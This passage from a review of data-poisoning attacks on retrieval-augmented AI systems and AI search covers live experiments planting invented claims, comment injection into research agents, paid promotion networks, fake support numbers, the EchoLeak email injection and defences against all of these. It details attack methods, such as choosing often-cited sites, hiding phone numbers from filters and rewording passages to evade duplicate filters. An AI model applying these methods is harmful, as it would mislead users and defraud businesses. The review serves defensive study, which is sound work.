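An agent does harm through an action only if it retrieves the planted text, adopts it and then carries out the step:

$$P(\text{wrong action}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{adopted})$$

The 85% from the policy-base study measures only the first factor, and the building-regulations study does not measure effects beyond the answer. AgentPoison's tests also measured the intended final effect, which occurred less often than successful retrieval.

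The last factor depends largely on what the surrounding software allows. If the shop's assistant can only answer questions, a customer who is told "90 days" still has to persuade someone to take back the laptop. If it can issue refunds, the same false sentence can cost the shop money before anyone reads it, unless the payment system checks the purchase date itself.

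## What has happened to deployed assistants and AI search

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers set up the system themselves, so they knew what the corpus contained and which passages reached the model. Products such as ChatGPT and Google's AI search draw on the live web, and outsiders see only the answers and the links. The strongest evidence about these products comes from experiments in which researchers publish a text and compare the answers before and after. Observed campaigns show that people use such methods to make money, but they seldom show how often the methods work. A journalist's demonstration shows only that an attack can succeed.

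### An invented concept on ten live services

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the most informative live experiment, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Before publishing anything, they asked ten AI search services 120 questions and recorded which sites the services cited. A service's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, and many of those sites let anyone post. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited sites, and found that neither opening an account nor publishing was very difficult on 15 of them.

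In April 2026 they published 27 articles, covering three topics on nine sites that the services often cited:

- an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"
- the question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, with statistics from an invented report
- an invented split keyboard

Each article contained made-up names and figures, so the researchers could recognise their text in an answer even if the answer had no link. They then questioned all ten services every day for a week.

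Eight services cited the invented concept, but only three cited the opinion articles and only three cited the keyboard articles. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, highlighted the four English-web tools among the eight. The percentages below are measured from the day each tool first cited an article on the topic.

| Tool | Answers citing the concept articles | Answers repeating an invented detail about the concept | Answers citing the opinion articles | Answers citing the keyboard articles |
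|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% | 53% | none | none |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% | none | none |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% | 11% | none |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% | none | none |

A tool can cite an article without adopting its claim. Perplexity linked to the concept articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. The percentages also exclude the days before a tool found the articles, and services that never found them. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained an invented detail. If each topic accounted for a third of the answers, the share citing an article was about 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion.

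In a further, more successful test, the researchers invented ten more topics, including a toy, a snack shop and a television show, and put one post about each on the three sites that had worked best. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail, so in this test answers that cited a post usually repeated its claims too.

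### Why topics with little competing text are easiest

For the laptop question, a planted page has to score above 0.70 because the shop has several relevant passages. If a customer asks instead about a returns scheme that doesn't exist, the best genuine passages might score only 0.40, and a page that names the scheme would outrank them without any optimisation. The model would then receive none of the correct passages that sharply cut attack success rates in the laboratory, and it couldn't have learned about the scheme in training.

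The question about junior programmers is at the other extreme, since people had already written a great deal about it. The keyboard probably falls in between, because its name was new but a question about which keyboard to buy also matches years of reviews of real keyboards.

Liu and colleagues did not isolate this cause, because the novelty of the topic, the amount of competing text and the kind of question all changed together. One service, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, doesn't fit the explanation, because it never cited the invented concept but cited both the opinion and the keyboard articles on the first day.

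### Choosing the site, and deleting the text

Where the researchers posted mattered more than how much they posted. They wrote five pairs of matched articles about little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site the services often cited and the other on a site the services rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. On the most successful of the rarely cited sites, it took 20 posts before any service used one. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. An attacker may therefore do better with one post on a popular platform than with their own website.

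The researchers deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao, a ByteDance assistant, kept citing the concept articles throughout the remaining four days of the test. A site that deletes a post usually doesn't control the copies that a search service has stored.

The researchers also paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often.

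For ethical reasons, the team avoided health, finance and politics. The results don't show whether the services are more careful on those subjects.

### A short comment on a page that agents keep finding

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied agents that run many web searches and write a report. They found that differently worded questions on a subject often lead an agent to the same Reddit thread or YouTube video. An attacker could therefore add a comment to a page that already ranks well instead of trying to make a new page rank.

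The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, which used real Google results and GPT-4o-mini. For each topic, they chose the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever that page appeared, their software added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the snippet the agent received, so the researchers posted nothing on the web.

| Agent | Runs in which the page came up | All reports that named the invented entity | Reports that named it when the page came up |
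|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

Results varied greatly by topic. When a search returned the chosen page, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of reports and STORM named it in all of them. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and 0% for STORM. On two topics about dietary supplements, the chosen pages rarely appeared, because repeated searches returned few of the same user-written pages.

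These rates assume that the attacker's words end up in the snippet, but a search engine picks about 25 words to represent a long thread and may well pick others. The team also tested whole Reddit threads, which avoids this assumption, but in that test it added about 130 words to each of up to three threads. The invented entity then appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, even though the added text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. Neither this test nor the 13-word snippet test shows what a 13-word comment would do in a full thread.

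The experiment also didn't attack a commercial product. One of the June press reports, Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit), correctly describes an isolated test, but its headline implies an attack on ChatGPT. For commercial agents, the Cornell team could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may be much harder to manipulate through such pages, although an agent can also use pages that it doesn't cite.

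After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said people were already attempting such manipulation there. The researchers then simulated an attack using 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM received the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Paid promotion on a large scale

The largest documented campaign is commercial and mostly concerns ordinary products. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor of generative engine optimisation, then traced the accounts that published them to other accounts promoting the same clients. They collected the output of 1,985 accounts on three platforms and identified 466,357 articles as probable paid promotion. The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts,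 but those on the video platform Bilibili have a median of nine followers.

In October 2026 the team asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the kinds of questions that the articles target. All nine cited the network's articles. Pages by known network accounts made up 4.5% of the pages cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but that includes genuine coverage. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the team chose questions on which the network was active.

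Answers from eight of the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68%. These figures don't measure the promotion's effect, because nobody knows how often the answers would have named the client without it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of live engines, found that a page has to appear in search results to be cited, but that the model's own knowledge also affects which brands an answer names.

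One case gives clearer evidence of influence. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described "one king and four queens", and the king was one of the network's clients. The network had published 1,185 articles naming that brand. Of the 98 references behind the answers, 51 had the brand or the "king and queens" ranking in their titles.

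### Fake support numbers and phishing pages

Scammers have also planted false customer-service numbers across websites and social networks, in a campaign called Dark Sourcery. Someone who asks an assistant how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a call centre that charges far more than the airline would. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), three Israeli researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. The scammers add emojis and unusual characters to the numbers to get them past filters, and some of the posts are on government and university sites.

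The researchers count thousands of new posts a day and find that archived copies continue to supply the phone numbers after a site removes the original. The figure of 374 counts brands under attack and doesn't measure how often an assistant gave out a false phone number or how many callers lost money.

In June 2026, Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, tested how often AI answers contain malicious links by asking nearly 3,000 questions about brands' web pages (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). Antipov (2026) gives the detailed figures in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Hackers have broken AI search). ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity returned 2,905 answers with 20,706 links. Malicious addresses appeared in 1.7% of the answers, or about 49, and made up 0.28% of the links. Perplexity did worst. In one answer, Copilot's first link was a phishing page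 that imitated the Wells Fargo login.

Netcraft's 2025 test mainly found unused addresses that the models had made up, whereas the newer links led to working sites that attackers controlled. Netcraft's figures still don't show how those sites got into the answers. The attackers may have written them for AI search, or the sites may have matched the questions simply because they copied a bank's wording.

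Two other reports cover deliberate attempts. Netcraft's 2025 report *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a campaign against coding assistants in which the attacker built a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain. According to TechRadar, Microsoft reported that criminals had got AI tools to recommend malicious downloads. Neither report gives a success rate.

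### Risky shops in the answers

In a November 2026 test, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it imitated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knock-offs. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

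These figures measure exposure and don't prove manipulation, because a fake shop that copies a real one will match questions about the brand even if its owner did nothing to target AI search. The rates also can't be compared with Netcraft's 1.7%, because Podqi's category includes sellers of knock-offs, while Netcraft counted malicious addresses.

Podqi found that scam sites were most likely to displace smaller brands, and that questions about regional websites were especially risky. Both results fit the pattern in the Fudan experiment, because a small brand has fewer accurate pages about it, and a brand without a regional website has no genuine page to compete with a false one.

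TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Landymore adds that some were copies of the websites of well-known brands that no longer exist. The brands' original owners no longer publish anything that could outrank the copies.

### Demonstrations by journalists

A BBC journalist invented a claim that he was a champion hot-dog eater and got ChatGPT to repeat it to other users. In March 2026, China's annual consumer-rights TV programme showed that a promotion service had, within days, got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind.

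Both demonstrations used claims that almost no other page would contradict, so they provide little evidence about attacks on well-covered subjects. They also include only successes, because a journalist would have no story to publish if the trick failed. The Fudan experiment is stronger evidence because it recorded failures too.

False text can also mislead an assistant when no attacker planted it. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

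### Company document stores

All of these cases involve the public web. Researchers usually assume that an attacker can add documents, but Zhang and colleagues at Cornell consider this often unrealistic for private stores. Incoming email is an obvious exception.

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's email and documents. An outsider could send an ordinary-looking email, which Copilot might later retrieve when the user asked about a related subject. Aim's researchers described how to make this more likely with one long email whose sections covered many common office topics. If the system split the email into chunks, each chunk could match a different question, so the attacker could reach the model without knowing what the user would ask.

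The fetched email contained hidden commands to leak data, so EchoLeak was indirect prompt injection rather than planted falsehoods. But an email that falsely announced a new returns policy could enter the prompt in the same way. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The fix closed a route for leaking data, but it could hardly stop Copilot from fetching outsiders' emails altogether, because searching a user's email is part of its purpose.

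Much less is known about attacks that plant false facts in companies' document stores. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often attackers try this, how many companies index text from outsiders, or how often an internal assistant has given a planted answer. Outside researchers can't question these assistants as they can ChatGPT. Companies may also miss an attack, because a false document can arrive by email or through a support form without a break-in, and the resulting answer may look like an ordinary mistake. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence that these stores are safe.

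### How providers have responded

Google and OpenAI both declined to treat the fake support numbers as a security flaw. When the Dark Sourcery researchers reported them, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that answers vary from one query to the next. A researcher can account for that variation by asking the same question many times and reporting a rate, as the Fudan team did. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said that their own systems had not been breached and that the problem was not theirs to fix.

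The Fudan team sent its findings to the providers of all ten services. The providers of six, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged receipt and said they would consider the findings in future work on their products.

Google has also searched the public web for known patterns of planted instructions aimed at AI systems. Such a search would miss false phone numbers and fake product reviews, which contain no instructions.

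Search services seem to filter out much conventional spam. Antipov's article on the Netcraft test cites another study, from Fudan University, in which AI search systems blocked 99.78% of ordinary attempts to manipulate search rankings. Methods designed specifically for AI search doubled the chance that manipulated text would reach an answer.

Services also change which sites they rely on, sometimes abruptly. In August, Search Engine Land (2026) covered a report that Reddit's citations in ChatGPT Search had fallen by 86% in four days. The drop may have been unrelated to poisoning, but it means that an attack that depends on Reddit threads could lose much of its reach within a week, and that a measured success rate may be out of date within months.

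Several online communities tightened their moderation after finding posts intended to influence AI answers. Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owner of a suspicious automated account to prove that a person is behind it. Short comments will be hard to police, because moderators can spot a long advertisement more easily than a few words in an otherwise normal post.

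China's government has gone further than the companies. After the television programme in March, its internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI and named malicious marketing through generative engine optimisation as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues point out that such actions have targeted individual vendors and articles, while the network they mapped spreads its work across thousands of accounts.

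## Defences and what they cost

Platforms and regulators can act against planted text on the public web, but the operator of a RAG system can act only on its own pipeline. The operator can control what enters the corpus, filter what the retriever returns, change how passages share the context window or how the model reads them, and trace a bad answer to its source. In *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that defences of the corpus need to catch up, because the most persistent harm begins there.

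### Controlling what enters the corpus

If the shop's assistant answers returns questions only from pages that its policy team publishes, a customer can't plant the 90-day passage through a review or a support ticket. This stops outsiders from carrying out any of the three attacks, and it doesn't require software that can detect false statements. However, the assistant can't use helpful information from customers, and someone has to approve each new page.

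The shop can reduce that drawback by putting policy pages in one store and customers' text in another, and searching only the first for questions about policy. The system then has to classify each question correctly. Neither measure helps if an attacker takes over an employee's account.

Provenance is a record of where a text came from and who has changed it. Xu and colleagues describe two systems that check it. D-RAG uses decentralised records, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a cryptographic record to the path from evidence to answer. Such a record can prove who published a page but not that the page is true. It also has to stay attached to the text through every later step. In the building-regulations test, planted claims survived in graph descriptions that no longer recorded their source document.

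RAGShield checks the content itself on entry, comparing numerical claims across sources and over time. Xu and colleagues report that it works well even against attackers who know its rules. A check like this should catch a 90-day limit that conflicts with six other pages. It could also hold up a genuine change to 45 days until the shop updates those pages.

Researchers have tested entry controls much less than later defences, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. They are also of little use to a service that searches the open web.

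### Filters and their false alarms

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly. Shafran and colleagues reported that their blocking texts differed markedly from clean ones in perplexity, but *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported considerable overlap between clean and malicious documents. Both results could hold if the texts differed, since an optimised string is often gibberish while a false passage written by GPT-4 reads normally. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable check for crude relevance manipulation but works poorly against fluent falsehoods.

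Duplicate filters look for texts that are too similar, so they target groups of planted passages and the stuffing they cause. Lee and Kim tested several such filters on 500 questions from their Sybil benchmark, in which six planted passages support the same false answer.

| Filter | Groups of near-identical copies caught | Reworded groups caught | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
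| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

An attacker who knows about the word-overlap filter can defeat it completely by rewording the poisoned passages. A filter that compares embeddings is harder to evade because the reworded passages still make the same claim, but it can also flag legitimate passages, since those on the same subject resemble each other too.

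The last column understates the problem for a whole search result, because it counts pairs. Five legitimate passages form ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 12.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.121)^{10} \approx 0.72$$

At the 0.95 threshold, it would be about 17%. Pairs that share a passage aren't independent, so the real figures are probably lower, but they would still be well above the rate for one pair.

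Lee and Kim also report that a perplexity filter and a test that rewords the user's question each flag more than 95% of the groups. These results are hard to accept as successes. The filter flags perplexity below 100, which would include much ordinary prose, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it. The rewording test flags a group if at least one planted passage remains after the rewording, which seems to measure whether the attack survived.

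*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies a similar idea to the corpus before retrieval. It clusters the texts by their embeddings and removes those too close to a cluster's centre, on the theory that planted texts for one question form a tight group. This could also remove product pages written from a template, which would form tight groups too. The filter might miss five planted texts among millions, because they could sit far from the centre of a much larger cluster unless the software creates a very large number of clusters.

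### Packing rules

Limits per source and rules that favour variety are aimed at context window stuffing. A limit per account is easy to evade with more accounts, and the promotion network that Tang and colleagues traced had 1,985 of them. Variety rules don't depend on identity. One common rule, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time by the score

$$0.7\, s(q,c) - 0.3 \max_{c' \in C} s(c,c')$$

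where *C* is the set of passages already chosen. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are adjustable. Suppose the system has already picked the planted laptop passage that scores 0.88. The table shows three candidates for the second place.

| Candidate | Match with the question | Similarity to the chosen passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the planted passage | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.315 |
| Reworded planted passage | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.375 |
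| Best legitimate passage | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.363 |

The rule keeps out the near-copy, but a planted passage with different enough wording still gets in.

The rule also penalises legitimate passages that agree with one another. Suppose the system picks the best legitimate passage second. The next legitimate one matches the question at 0.80 but has a similarity of 0.90 to the one just chosen, so it scores 0.29. A passage about delivery times, with a match of only 0.62 and a similarity of 0.35 to both chosen passages, scores 0.33, so the system picks it third. The reader would then have one passage for 30 days, one for 90 and one about delivery. In the RSB experiments, several correct passages side by side gave strong protection, which a variety rule can remove. Bala's packer, which balanced variety with relevance, improved ordinary answers, but nobody seems to have tested such rules against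 planted text.

### Reading each passage separately

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has the model answer the question once for each passage, with only that passage in its context, and then combines the answers. This prevents a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others.

The simplest version counts each answer as a vote. Suppose all five laptop passages give 30 days. Each planted passage that enters the top five replaces the lowest-ranked legitimate one and adds a vote for 90 days.

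| Planted passages | Votes for 30 | Votes for 90 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 30 days |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 days |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 90 days |

To derive the general rule, let *k*′ be the number of planted passages. Among the *k* − *k*′ legitimate passages that remain, let *v*₁ be the votes for the leading answer and *v*₂ those for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. They can't take votes from the leader, because the model never reads a planted passage alongside a legitimate one. The answer therefore can't change if

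$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

If every legitimate passage agrees, *v*₁ is *k* − *k*′ and *v*₂ is 0, so the condition becomes *k*′ < *k*/2. The method therefore has to assume that planted passages are a minority, because a method that only counts passages can't distinguish three false and two true passages from three true and two false ones.

The guarantee is weaker when some passages don't contain the answer. Suppose only the top two laptop passages state the limit, and the other three produce "I don't know", which the vote ignores. One planted passage loses by two votes to one, but two planted passages force a tie. Planted passages therefore have to be a minority of the passages that answer the question, not just a minority of the five. The guarantee also covers only whether planted passages can change the answer, so if the legitimate passages agree on an outdated limit, the vote still returns it.

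Simple voting doesn't work for free-text answers, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues so built two other versions. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords alone. The other adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate readings, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

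The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google Search and 100 questions per data set. "Guaranteed" is the share of questions the model will answer correctly whatever one planted passage contains.

| System | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, guaranteed | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61% | none | 57% | none |
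| RobustRAG, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| RobustRAG, probabilities | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, so it is much stronger evidence than a test against existing attacks. The success rate of an attack with one PoisonedRAG passage on RealtimeQA fell from 76% to 11% with the keyword method and to 3% with the probability method. In a further test with a Mistral model, the guaranteed share fell to zero when the attacker planted five of the ten passages.

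Zhou and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they ran the keyword version without an attack. GPT-4o scored 45% on Natural Questions, compared with 76% for ordinary RAG, and 54% on HotpotQA, compared with 82%. A model that reads one passage at a time can't combine facts from two articles, as many HotpotQA questions require. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

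The two papers also report different slowdowns. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG's, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. Zhou and colleagues counted 11 model calls per question, so they may have run the calls one after another, although the defence's design allows them to run in parallel.

Reading passages in small groups recovers some accuracy but weakens the protection. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with provable aggregation, samples sets of three from eight retrieved texts. In its default test, 20% of the texts are planted, which rounds down to one. Of the 56 possible sets, 35 (62.5%) exclude that text. If two texts, a quarter of the total, are planted, only 20 sets (36%) exclude both, so most sets are spoiled if one false passage is enough to spoil a set.

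### Clustering and the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG is designed for the case that defeats RobustRAG, in which planted passages outnumber legitimate ones. Its first stage splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously similar. A check on shared word sequences is meant to prevent it from discarding legitimate passages whose embeddings are close to that of a planted one. In the second stage, the model writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages, discards conflicting material and chooses the more reliable basis for its answer.

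The table shows attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted passage, because one text can't form a group, but the second stage handles that case. Processing took a little over twice as long as in ordinary RAG, and accuracy didn't fall when there was no attack.

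The bottom row shows that TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly when every retrieved passage was false. In that case, the method depends on the model supplying the answer from its training. This is possible for Natural Questions, where the same model scored 70% without retrieval, but it wouldn't be for questions about a shop's returns policy.

Zhou and colleagues also tried planted passages that varied in meaning, logic and style. With a Mistral model, the success rate was 8% when all the passages were planted, compared with 1% for the original texts. This is a useful test of rewording, but the attacker didn't optimise the passages to fall into different clusters.

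### Using the model's attention

While a language model writes an answer, its attention weights show how strongly each new token draws on each token of the input. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, use these weights to find passages with unusual influence. If *a*ᵢ is the attention that the answer gives to the most-attended tokens of passage *i*, the passage's share is

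$$\text{share}_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

If five passages each have a 0.2 share of the attention, the variance is zero. If one has 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, the variance is 0.04, and the filter removes the dominant passage. The reasoning is that one planted passage can override four honest ones only if the model relies on it heavily. However, attention doesn't prove influence, and the researchers describe it only as a convenient indicator.

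The filter raised accuracy by up to about 20% over other defences. The researchers also built attacks designed to spread attention more evenly, which succeeded up to 35% of the time. The filter needs the model's attention weights, which commercial services generally don't provide, but the operator can use weights from a second, open model instead.

Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume that planted passages are a minority, that the honest ones agree, and that at least two of the honest ones support the right answer. The last condition matters because a lone passage with the right answer would also attract most of the attention, and the filter could remove it.

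SDAG, a 2026 method covered by Xu and colleagues, uses sparse attention to restrict connections between documents. In an ordinary model, tokens in a later passage can draw on those in an earlier one, so a planted passage can alter how the model processes the passages after it. SDAG's restriction resembles RobustRAG's isolation and doesn't need a separate model call for each passage, but it lacks the vote that produces RobustRAG's guarantee. A passage that calls the 30-day rule outdated could still sway the model when it writes the answer. The operator also has to be able to modify the model's attention, which rules out most models available only through an online service.

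### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once someone has noticed a bad answer, the operator can look for the text that caused it. A simple test is to remove one passage and see how much less likely the answer becomes. This works for a single planted passage, but if there are five, removing any one leaves four that support the same falsehood, so each looks harmless.

Published methods use more signals. RAGForensics has a language model examine the retrieved texts alongside the reported answer. RAGOrigin, as Tran and colleagues describe it, also analyses each text's retrieval rank, its relevance and its effect on the output. AttnTrace uses attention to reduce the computation needed. All of these methods need someone to report the error first, and an operator who doesn't log the passages retrieved for each answer may be unable to use them.

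*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which looks for the planted answer before the system replies. TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each passage that most influence the model. If the same influential phrase recurs in several passages, TRACE tests it again and may raise an alarm. With Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 95% to 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks, compared with 92% to 96% for RAGForensics, and took about 1.2 seconds per question instead of 9. That comparison used TRACE's most sensitive settings and didn't include false alarms.

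At more balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, an operator would get about 150 false alarms for each attack detected. On 17 clean questions for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, because honest passages that agree repeat phrases just as planted ones do. The balanced settings require a phrase to recur in four of five passages, so an attack that relies on one planted text would normally escape detection.

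Even after the operator finds and deletes the text, copies may remain in an agent's memory or a search service's archive.

### What the RSB benchmark found, and what has changed

The RSB benchmark is the broadest comparison of defences. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks and concluded that detection alone had a negligible effect on most attacks, while a combined method worked better but gave only partial protection. The table shows some of their results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved passages lead to its answer, and AstuteRAG has it reconcile the passages with its own knowledge.

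| Defence | False answers, PoisonedRAG (black-box) | False answers, CorruptRAG-AK | Refusals, discouraging passage | Correct answers, Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 87% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% | 89% | 87% | 96% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 97% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 0% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 1% | 95% |
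| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 11% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 82% |

The two detection filters had almost no effect. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated refusals but did little against PoisonedRAG. A passage that discourages the model from answering doesn't supply a competing answer, so the model can still recover the right one by reasoning about the question or using its own knowledge.

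Phantom's planted text was never retrieved in this setup, so the Phantom column shows roughly how much each defence reduces accuracy when no attack gets through. Rewording the question cut correct answers from 99% to 69%, and TrustRAG cut them to 82%. These losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers excluded questions that the undefended system refused to answer.

TrustRAG held all 13 attacks to a success rate of 6% or less on Natural Questions, a better result than "only in part" suggests. The attacks still lowered accuracy, and the system answered only 67% to 82% of the questions correctly. That verdict also covers 14 other data sets, and GPT-4o-mini probably already knows many of the answers in Natural Questions.

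The defences published in final form since then only partly change the verdict. Attention and token influence are better signals than perplexity, so detection is no longer as weak as RSB found. But the attention filter works only when planted passages are a minority, and TRACE works only when several of them agree. Using both might cover more cases, but it would also produce both kinds of false alarm. Xu and colleagues found few defences tested against attackers who knew about them, and no shared test for comparing arbitrary defences.

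### When one source is right and the majority is wrong

Suppose the shop extends its limit from 30 to 45 days and updates one page, while four older pages still list 30. RobustRAG's vote favours the old limit by four to one. If the model does answer 45, it is probably giving most of its attention to the new page, which the attention filter may then remove. These methods can't distinguish a genuine update from a CorruptRAG passage, which also contradicts the other pages and describes them as outdated.

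The text alone can't settle such a case, but provenance can. The operator could give each passage a weight according to who is able to write to its store. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are now the total weights behind the two leading answers, and *u* is the weight of a passage from a store that outsiders can write to, the earlier condition becomes

$$V_1 - V_2 > k'u$$

If the official policy page has a weight of 5 and every other passage has a weight of 1, the page would outvote four planted passages. The weight would have no effect if an attacker pushed the page out of the top five passages that reach the reader, so the system should search the trusted store separately and reserve a place for the result. Weighting also concentrates the risk, because an attacker who alters the official page could then outvote four genuine passages.

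It is difficult to find a sound basis for the weights. They can't come from what a text says about itself, because AuthChain exploits such claims by inventing institutions. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings or dates either, because attackers can manipulate both. Two other methods are less strict. ReliabilityRAG uses reliability scores from the retriever, and RA-RAG weights passages by the estimated credibility of their sources. If a system estimates credibility from how often sources agree, accounts in a network can raise one another's scores by making the same claims.

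A shop knows which of its pages are official, but a service that searches the whole web has no list of official pages for most subjects. The only pages about the invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol" were the researchers' own, so any vote would have favoured those pages. The service could refuse to answer until a source it already trusts covers the subject, but it would also refuse many legitimate questions about new products and small businesses.
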